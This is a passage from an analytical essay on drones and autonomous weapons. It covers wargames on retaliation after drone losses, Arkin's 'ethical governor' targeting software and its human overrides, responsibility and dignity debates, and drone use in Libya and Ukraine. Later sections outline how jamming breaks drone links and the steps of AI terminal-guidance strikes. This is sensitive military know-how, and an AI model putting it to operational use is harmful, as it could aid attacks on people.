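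The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, asked experts and members of the public about similar choices in 2016 for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. Almost 70 percent were willing to send drones into contested territory, and fewer were willing to send crewed aircraft, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*.

There are no experiments on presidents, so Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied their words instead. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017) estimates George W. Bush's and Barack Obama's attitudes to risk during the war in Afghanistan by scoring the verbs they used. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, Macdonald and Schneider wrote that Obama disliked risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush accepted more risk and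 was readier to use crewed aircraft. Uncrewed strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

If they are right, drones may change the behaviour of cautious leaders most, because fear of casualties would otherwise hold them back. But Obama also had many more armed drones than Bush, and two presidents are too few to separate the effect of temperament from the effect of supply. The study is about which weapon a president prefers, so it doesn't show whether either of them would have ordered fewer attacks without drones.

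Drones remove the danger to a pilot, but soldiers near the target may see the risk differently because they care more about whether the bomb will hit the enemy and miss them. Macdonald and Schneider reported in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018) that troops on the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. A reply in War on the Rocks pointed to the fight for Raqqa in Syria, where allied forces kept asking for drones although other aircraft were available.

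### Retaliation after the loss of a drone

Lin-Greenberg's best-known experiment, described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) and more briefly in *Game of Drones* (2019), examined how military planners respond when a drone or a crewed aircraft is shot down. In autumn 2017 he divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

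All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes on Katunia, and two of them also planned to send forces into the country to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed strikes. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator".

Only seven teams played, but the split between them is unlikely to be due to luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have given the scenario with a dead crew to exactly the three teams that wanted strikes only once in 35 times. The small sample is a bigger problem for prediction. The players were Americans with military experience who worked for half an hour and had no voters, allies or president to answer to. The game shows that losing a drone can produce a milder response and how people reason their way to it, but not how often real governments would respond that way.

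The teams with drones still proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force, because they feared that Katunia would otherwise try again. One team planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to strike if there was another attack. That plan would have put pilots back in the place where Katunia had just fired a missile. The game stopped after one round, so it could not show what would happen next.

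The teams that lost an MC-12 had also lost four people, so they could have been reacting to the deaths or to an attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated these explanations in surveys by varying what happened to the pilot. He asked the 78 officers and the 1,609 members of the public to choose among doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force and an airstrike on the missile site. The table shows the public's answers, combining the results for weak and strong opponents.

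| What the rival shot down | Officers: show of force or airstrike | Officers: airstrike | Public: show of force or airstrike | Public: airstrike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Among officers, support for an airstrike depended mostly on whether the pilot died. Six of 19 supported one when the pilot was rescued and four of 19 when there was no pilot, a very small difference. The public sample is large enough to show that attacking a crewed aircraft provokes people even when the pilot is rescued. A later survey of 158 officers showed a similar pattern. A rescued pilot may still have nearly died, and people may want to punish the attempt.

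### More losses, each with a milder response

Lin-Greenberg asked the same kinds of people about the opposite situation, in which a rival's armed aircraft approaches a coalition base in the Middle East and ignores radio calls. Of the officers who read about a drone, 51 percent thought shooting it down was appropriate, compared with 10 percent of those who read about a crewed aircraft. Among the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent. The two aircraft posed the same threat, but many respondents reasoned that destroying a drone would send a message without killing anyone.

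Drones may therefore draw more attacks, which weakens the claim that they calm a crisis. Suppose that 100 crewed aircraft and 100 drones approach the base. If the defenders acted on the officers' answers, they would shoot down about 10 crewed aircraft and 51 drones. If every pilot shot down died and the countries that lost aircraft retaliated at the rates in the table, they would launch airstrikes after about 6 of the crewed losses and 11 of the drone losses. If having drones also led a country to fly more missions, the number of airstrikes after drone losses would be higher.

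This calculation is only an illustration, because it mixes answers to two different scenarios. If real planners behaved like the teams in the wargame, none of the drone losses would lead to strikes. But the calculation shows why a milder response to each loss does not guarantee a calmer crisis, since the number of losses also matters. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could wear out a government's patience.

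### Iran and the Global Hawk in June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said afterwards that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The next day he wrote that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that 150 people would die. He wrote that this was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead.

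The World (2022) concluded that the loss did not start a broader war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation is consistent with that conclusion and closely resembles what the players had said in 2017. But he had considered strikes even though the drone had no crew, and by his account he cancelled them because of the number of Iranians who would die. He might have gone ahead with a plan expected to kill very few people.

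Iran may also have chosen its target partly to avoid killing an American crew. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at an American aircraft flying nearby with about 35 people on board. If that is true, the incident fits both of Lin-Greenberg's findings, since Iran chose the drone and the United States held back from killing anyone in return.

He also compares two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a drone near the Syrian border, and Russia publicly denied losing any aircraft. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposing sanctions on Turkey. This comparison is better than most because both incidents involved the same two countries within weeks of each other. But Russia could deny that a small drone was its own, which it couldn't do with a jet whose pilot had died,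 so deniability may explain part of the difference.

### Whether threats to send drones are believable

The usual theory is that costly threats are more believable, which would make a threat to send drones a weak one.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, had already challenged this theory in a 2014 essay. She later surveyed 259 foreign military officers for *Cheap fights, credible threats*, and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones could show resolve. Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* lists three advantages she sees in drones: a country can keep using them through a long conflict, they make precise punishment more certain, and they change the relative costs of war. An opponent may doubt that a government will keep losing soldiers for ten years, but has much less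 reason to doubt that it will keep flying drones. Johnson wanted military robots in 2003 for much the same reason.

Zegart was writing partly about future drones that could survive modern air defences. A country that can shoot down every drone has little reason to fear them, however long the sender is willing to continue. Her survey also measured officers' opinions about threats, and they might judge differently if their own country were the target.

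Some American planners still thought that a crew made a threat stronger. In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), Lin-Greenberg said that some players who could choose between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, the bomber to show resolve and the drone to show capability. The two findings are compatible if sending a crew shows how much a government cares at the start of a crisis, while using drones shows how long it can carry on.

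### Escalation that nobody intends

In every experiment so far, people decided what to do next. With autonomous weapons, machines on both sides could respond to each other before anyone makes a decision. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warned that even remotely operated drones could cause or worsen crises between states, but their operators have time to stop.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, describes how autonomous weapons could start fighting by mistake. Suppose two countries' weapons patrol close to each other during a crisis. Each side fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack, so it programs them to fire back at once. Neither will show its software to the other, so nobody can test how the two systems behave together. A sensor then mistakes a flash of sunlight for a rocket launch.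 One side's weapons fire, the other's correctly detect an attack and return fire, and both are then responding to real shots.

As a hypothetical example, if each side's machines need half a second to detect and answer a shot, and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand what is happening, the machines can exchange 40 shots before anyone intervenes, even though the supervisor is on the loop the whole time. By then there may be damage and deaths, and each government may believe that the other started it.

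Altmann and Sauer compared escalation between opposing autonomous weapons to flash crashes on stock markets, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. This can happen even when each program works as its owner intended. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but two enemies have no shared authority that can switch off both sides' weapons. They could limit the danger by keeping their autonomous weapons apart, or by requiring a person to approve the first shot, though waiting for approval would sometimes mean firing too late.

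RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), set in a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also thought that machines might be worse than people at recognising signals, particularly an opponent's attempt to de-escalate. One exploratory game can show that unintended escalation is conceivable, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely it is, because the designers had to decide in advance how the imaginary machines would behave.

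The RAND players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. Wong and her colleagues thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. When no soldiers are at risk, a government can instead show commitment by raising the level of autonomy, which gives up some of its ability to stop. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide that a Predator was not worth a war, and Trump cancelled his strikes with ten minutes left. Weapons set to return fire immediately would leave no time for either decision.

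## A robot designed to hold its fire: Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and its critics

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build a machine that would hold its fire where a frightened or angry soldier might shoot. In 2006 he took the idea to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He and his colleagues then designed the "ethical governor", software that checks each attack a robot is about to make and blocks any that would break its rules.

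His argument is about restraint within a war, not about the decision to start one.

### Why a machine might wait

A soldier who sees someone holding an object in a doorway may have to shoot within a second or risk being killed. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin pointed out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait, move closer and look again.

He expected robots to have other advantages. They could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person. They would feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this had contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Software can have a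 similar fault, since a network trained on thousands of pictures of armed men may classify a broom as a rifle. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their violations, which might make the soldiers behave better.

Arkin thought robots could do better than soldiers, though he did not expect them to be perfect. He relied heavily on an Army survey to show how much room there was for improvement.

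### What troops told the Army in 2006

Between late August and early October 2006, an Army mental health team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. It was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The table combines figures that Arkin quotes with figures on torture from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

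| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

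About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Troops who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

These numbers are bad, but they support Arkin's case only indirectly. The team had chosen the units most exposed to combat, according to the Sun Journal, so the answers may not represent the whole force. The survey also did not measure how often troops wrongly shot someone, so it gives no error rate to compare with a robot's. And robots aren't the only remedy. Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, said that under good leaders, people who have "a bad thought" don't act on it.

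Arkin also cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of 400 men fired at the enemy, although 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since questioned those figures. Arkin used them to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but reluctance to kill is also a form of restraint, and a machine without fear or anger would lack that too.

### How the governor decides

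The name comes from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running at a safe speed. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It works in six steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The perception software classifies the target, for instance as a fighter or a civilian, and gives its certainty as a number, λ. People have set a minimum, τ, before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
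3. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
4. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
5. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction in the rules of engagement that requires the robot to attack this kind of target. If there is none, the robot holds its fire even if the attack would be lawful.
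6. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings for different weapons and release points, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable for a target of this importance.

If P₁ to Pₙ are the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, H the expected harm and L the limit on harm, the whole test is:

fire only if (λ ≥ τ) and not (P₁ or … or Pₙ) and (O₁ or … or Oₘ) and (H ≤ L)

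The fifth step, which is the most unusual, makes holding fire the default, so the robot fires too rarely if the people who write the rules forget an obligation. It may still fire when it shouldn't if they forget a prohibition.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes two ways people can overrule the governor. One operator can stop an attack immediately. Permitting an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior, and the operator must first acknowledge each rule the attack would break. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out the second override, so that people could only make the robot more cautious.

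In the ethical governor's design, an override reverses the governor's output, whether that was to permit or forbid an attack. With this single switch, an operator who had stopped a permitted attack could accidentally allow a forbidden one if the governor's output then changed. A working weapon would need separate controls for "stop" and "fire".

### The convoy and the taxi

In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a permitted zone. A hospital is to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The researchers had set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

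No prohibition protects the convoy, and the mission's rules require attacks on enemy convoys, so the governor estimates the harm. It starts with the bomb, which in the simulation is 90 percent effective against a small convoy, compared with 20 percent for a Hellfire. It rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. When it finds one that spares both buildings and destroys the convoy, the governor allows the drone to attack, although the blast may kill whoever is in the taxi.

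That result depends on how important the researchers had rated the target beforehand. They gave it a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which permits a low level of civilian harm. At 1, the governor would have had to find an attack that harmed no civilians or hold fire. A person had therefore decided that the convoy was worth the risk to the taxi before the software worked out where to drop the bomb.

Another simulation recreates a 2006 incident in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the fighters are near a cemetery, which it treats as protected cultural property. Under the actual law, such sites can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for fighting. The governor's simpler rule is more cautious, but an enemy who discovered it could shelter in cemeteries.

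The researchers simulated the drone, the landscape and the weapons, and invented the figures for the weapons' effects. They also assumed the robot could identify its targets accurately. The simulations therefore show that software can follow rules once it has the right facts, but they don't test whether it could get those facts from a camera over a real town. The team also tried out the screens that brief an operator before a mission, but did not yet know whether the briefing made people obey the law more often.

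Later work has mostly stayed in simulation. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues return to the convoy and the taxi. DARPA funded the project, which included researchers from Lockheed Martin. They propose scoring each use of a weapon, with 0 for an illegal use, 1 for one that barely meets the law, and higher scores for uses that exceed the legal minimum. They would run many variations of each scene, a harder test than a single example. The Naval Postgraduate School has also used simulations to demonstrate what it calls ethical control of uncrewed vessels.

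### Recognising civilians and surrender

Human Rights Watch warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons might never reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Wood replied in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that critics overstate what the law requires of a machine, because distinction is a duty of the people who use a weapon. Nobody expects a bomb to recognise a civilian, for example. On this view, if a weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, commanders should not use it near building sites.

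Surrender may also be easier to recognise than it seems. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, for example by dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and a machine can look for those gestures without working out what the soldier is thinking. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise. Wood notes that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it expects less of a pilot than of an infantryman in the trench. That standard is in tension with Arkin's promise of machines that move in for a better look. It could let an army lower its obligations by buying worse cameras, although the duty to take all feasible precautions should limit this.

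When fighters wear no uniforms, Wood would have the machine hold fire until somebody uses a weapon. An expendable robot can do this more easily than a soldier, which is the best argument for Arkin's view. But the robot would fail to identify a lookout who directs mortar fire by telephone, and its commander might not tolerate that for long.

The harm done by recognition errors depends on where the army sends the machine. Suppose a machine classifies 95 percent of people correctly, whether they are fighters or civilians. On a front line with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, it would label 931 soldiers and one civilian as targets. In a town with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it would label 19 fighters and 49 civilians as targets. A machine that looked safe in a front-line test would therefore be disastrous in the town. The certainty figure in Arkin's second step is meaningful only if the software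 takes into account the proportion of civilians in the area.

Better technology can answer this objection, and already has in part. Arkin wrote in a paper published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), that ethical software was probably a decade or two from use in battle. One difficulty he listed was that ethical rules are abstract, imprecise and sometimes in conflict. In 2009 his team had to translate each rule into formal logic, whereas current AI models can read rules of engagement in plain English and apply them to a description of a scene. Wood says that machines can already match clothing to enemy uniforms and that some weapons recognise signs of surrender. But the sources he cites on uniforms date from 2016 and 2020, and he gives no error rates from combat, where there is smoke and the enemy tries to deceive the camera.

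### Deciding how many deaths are acceptable

Proportionality is harder to automate. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff, and supposes that an attack could lawfully kill up to 20 civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms but also kill three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that an attacker who has only these two weapons must use the drone.

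He seems right about that choice, even though the drone would be aiming at the civilians it killed. But he had to set the limit of 20 himself. An AI system may predict deaths better than a staff officer, and perhaps also how much the loss of the headquarters would disrupt the enemy, but it can't measure how many cleaners' lives that disruption is worth, because that is a moral judgement.

Human commanders have no formula for this either, and they disagree with one another. A model that had learned from the decisions of many experienced commanders and lawyers might be more consistent than any one of them. Such a model would not need explicit rules, which weakens the objection by Strawser and two other philosophers, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to rules. If the software judged each target as it appeared, it could also solve the problem Sari raised,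 that nobody can judge proportionality before knowing the target. But somebody would still have to choose whose decisions it learned from.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked readers to imagine an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

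The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that learns from experience can do things they could not predict. Holding them responsible for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, as an artillery officer does by firing a shell. But if the aircraft really chose its own targets, punishing the commander would be unfair, because the commander could not control the choice.

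The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Punishment requires something that can suffer, and Sparrow doubted that machines ever would. If they could, they would be soldiers themselves, and sending them to war would no longer save soldiers' lives. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to bear the blame. Sparrow concluded that using them would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that somebody be answerable for each death, and without that "we treat our enemy like vermin".

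Sparrow accepted that existing autonomous weapons were still like artillery, so his argument does not rule out the governor that Arkin built. Arkin and colleagues also tried to settle who is responsible before a mission begins. The operator has to read and accept each obligation to use force, then type their name to take responsibility. The rules are readable and cannot change during the mission.

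That works for the rules, but the governor gets its facts from modern perception software, which learns from examples. If the software labels a surrendering soldier as a fighter with 97 percent certainty, the governor will correctly apply its rules to a false fact, and probably nobody will be able to explain the label. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" that arises when the operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do. Arkin kept learning out of his rules for this reason, but an army can't easily avoid it in perception software.

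Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did. This would be fairer than punishing an officer who had never agreed to take responsibility. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't necessarily make someone guilty, and the arrangement would make armies more careful only if that person could also refuse to deploy the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's starting point, arguing that the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them is incoherent.

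A more practical answer is to judge the decision to launch. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence college in Hawaii, argues that the real problem is unpredictability, because the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects. On this view, a commander who launches a machine that nobody has tested in similar conditions is reckless, whatever the machine does next. If testers have measured its error rate, the commander is responsible for accepting that rate. The college also expects AI systems to record the information they considered and the options they rejected, which could help investigators.

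This seems to close most of the gap. Nobody would deserve blame for some freak errors, but that is already true of shells and bombs, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. His objection would be strong again if armies used machines whose behaviour nobody could predict even roughly. Better testing can reduce that risk, but only if governments also investigate wrongful deaths and punish reckless launches.

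### Whether being killed by a machine violates dignity

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, granted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic. But he asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if it saved lives overall. He thought that a person should deliberate before taking a life, and that a machine could not understand the life it was taking. He called on states to suspend the development and use of such weapons while they agreed on rules.

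Better sensors can't resolve this objection, because it applies equally to a perfectly accurate weapon. A machine that truly understood death might resolve it, but would bring back Sparrow's problem of machines that have become soldiers.

Sparrow later made a related argument about the respect soldiers owe their enemies. Jenkins and Purves replied in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons don't differ in this way from weapons people already accept. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the people there. A landmine kills someone without anyone having decided to kill that person. A defender of Heyns could say that this is partly why landmines, which most states have banned, are wrong.

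The dignity objection is weakest when autonomous weapons would save many lives. If an autonomous drone would kill four civilians in a building and a bomb would kill ten, most people in the building would presumably prefer the drone. The objection is stronger when leaving the decision to a person would lead to few additional deaths, because then there is little to justify giving up human deliberation. It hardly applies to a weapon that only shoots down missiles.

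### What an army would order

Even a flawless governor would enforce whatever limits its owners chose. A commander losing a battle could ask for a lower certainty threshold, a larger permitted zone or a higher importance rating. Arkin's prototype permits even a high level of civilian harm when the importance rating is 5, the highest. Arkin required two people to authorise a change to the rules that come from the laws of war, but two officers under the same pressure may agree to it.

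In one case that Arkin and his colleagues studied, video footage from an American Apache helicopter shows the crew firing on three men planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. A calmer pilot might still have obeyed. A governor could have prevented that killing only if it recognised that the man was out of the fight and the person giving the instruction could not override it.

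Armies want robots mainly for reasons other than ethics. Arkin's 2017 paper for the UN listed four: needing fewer soldiers, fighting over a larger area, striking farther away and losing fewer of their own people. In slides for another talk, he noted that reducing ethical violations was not yet among the military's motives. DARPA's later funding suggests this has changed a little, but the wish for speed, as in Johnson's proposal for instant return fire in cities, works against reducing such violations.

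Price also limits how long a robot can hold its fire. Arkin's robot can wait only if its owner can afford to lose it, which rules out machines as expensive as the Army's robotic combat vehicle. A cheap drone is expendable, but it usually has a worse camera, less computing power and a battery that may run out before the drone can distinguish a broom from a rifle.

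## Machines in combat: Libya and Ukraine

Arkin's governor stayed mostly in simulation, but armies have used other machines in combat. In Libya in 2020, a Turkish drone may have attacked retreating soldiers without a person choosing the targets. In Ukraine, people still pilot most of the machines, but software now steers many drones through the last part of an attack. Robots have also assaulted Russian positions there without infantry beside them.

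### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish state-owned company STM makes the Kargu-2, a loitering munition with four rotors. Its crew can fly it by hand or let it operate by itself. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu explained in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that STM designed it to attack people, unlike the Harpy, which hunts radars. Its software classifies images from its camera, and the munition explodes close to the target.

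In the spring of 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government was driving the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli with Turkish help. The United Nations (2021) panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and fleeing troops. The panel identified the drones as uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons had been set to attack without a data link to their operators, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

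Many readers took this as proof that a machine had chosen and killed a person by itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treated it as confirmation that autonomous weapons were in use. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew attention to the passage, wrote more cautiously that it would probably be the first known case "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*.

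The United Nations panel's account doesn't establish that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. The panel wrote that remotely operated aircraft "or" autonomous weapons attacked the retreating troops, so the aircraft could have made every attack. It identified nobody killed by a Kargu-2. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, and an operator may have used the link to pick the target. The panel's cited sources for its whole account of how the fighting changed were confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, its own analysis, think-tank papers and social media. It was investigating illegal arms shipments, so Turkey's supply of the drones mattered more to it than how they found their targets.

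STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button before the Kargu-2 attacks and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes, according to the EurAsian Times (2021). He said the software only navigates and distinguishes between people, animals and vehicles. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, conceded that Turkey had the technology to let the drone attack autonomously but denied that Turkey had done so.

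Both men had reasons to deny it, since STM hoped to export the drone and Turkey was accused of breaking an embargo. The company also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. In a later announcement, STM called a new version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" and then described a test in which it dived on its target "under operator control". The advertising and the denial are therefore weak evidence of what happened in Libya.

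UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concluded that it was impossible to say whether the drones had been autonomous, partly because someone on the ground cannot tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one. It guessed that the drones could pick out moving objects but could not set priorities or apply legal principles, which would put them in a grey zone. Under the less demanding definition used here, a drone that picked out a truck and attacked it with nobody intervening would be an autonomous weapon, however crude its software. The main doubt about Libya is therefore whether any drone did this, and investigators could probably settle it only with the settings and logs of a particular drone or the testimony of its crew.

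The panel's findings on the wider campaign may be more relevant to restraint than the Kargu-2 is. Before Turkey intervened, the war had been low-intensity, and both sides had given priority to avoiding casualties. Turkey then sent drones, jammers, air defences, frigates and advisers, and the government went on the offensive. Uncrewed aircraft helped an outside state change the course of a war without sending a large army, much as Wood proposed for countries under attack. But Turkey sent so much other equipment that it is hard to isolate the drones' effect.

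### How jamming breaks the link

The most common strike weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so a jammer can block them with noise.

The pilot is at a disadvantage because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from a jammer beside the target, and the pilot and jammer transmit with equal power. The jammer is 20 times closer, so its noise is 400 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's signal. The drone also has to descend to hit its target, and hills or buildings may then block the signal. The link therefore tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

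Onboard guidance, usually called terminal guidance, takes over at that point. According to Trench Art, a newsletter, Ukrainian units first adopted it on a large scale for short-range FPV drones in 2025, and for fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front in 2026. An attack on a vehicle goes roughly like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone finds the vehicle, and people decide to attack it.
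2. A pilot flies an armed drone towards it by hand. On longer flights, software can navigate without satellites by comparing roads and rivers below with stored images, according to a description by Ukraine's defence ministry in Euromaidan Press (2026).
3. About a kilometre away, the software recognises the vehicle in the video. The pilot confirms the target and locks on to it.
4. The software follows the vehicle from one video frame to the next and corrects the drone's course.
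5. Jamming cuts the link, but the drone keeps flying. Russian forces intercepted video of a Ukrainian drone doing this, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.
6. The drone hits the vehicle and explodes. Another drone has to film the result.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by "Mex" described a 20-kilometre attack on what looked like a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

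The pilot is still in the loop in such an attack but may not be able to stop it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot locks on, nobody can call the drone off during that time, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. Earlier software recognised targets from about 300 metres, which the same drone covers in 11 seconds. In good conditions, the software can now recognise them from 2 kilometres. The longer range makes the drone more useful, but if the link fails, nobody can stop it for up to 72 seconds.

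### How much guidance helps

The best-known hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in March 2025. It reports that drones succeeded in around 10 to 20 percent of attacks without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. With autonomous navigation, Ukrainian units could often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine.

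Those figures are roughly consistent. An army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average if each has a 15 percent chance of success, and 1.3 if each has a 75 percent chance. But CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who had an interest in good results. A strike could also count as accurate if it landed within a "reasonable radius". CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the higher success rates given for unguided drones, since an increase from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold. Guidance probably makes a large difference, but the percentages are best treated as estimates.

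Guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them and built nearly two million drones altogether. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Bondar thought the military wanted guided drones to make up at least half of its purchases in 2025.

By 2026 the technology was in use at much longer ranges. A defence source told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, can fly more than 200 kilometres and detect, track and attack targets autonomously. "AI targeting" could mean that the software itself chose a target, such as a truck on a road, or only that it found a target again after a person had chosen it.

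In early 2025 CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack and that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. A year later an article in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) said there was no evidence that any country had used an AI weapon without a human in the loop. Such evidence would be hard to get, as the argument over Libya shows. Kryzhanivska's report of Russian drones that need no operator came later, in December 2026. It still seems normal for a person to choose the target and for software to finish the attack, but nobody outside the two armies can say how common the exceptions are.

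### Assaults without infantry

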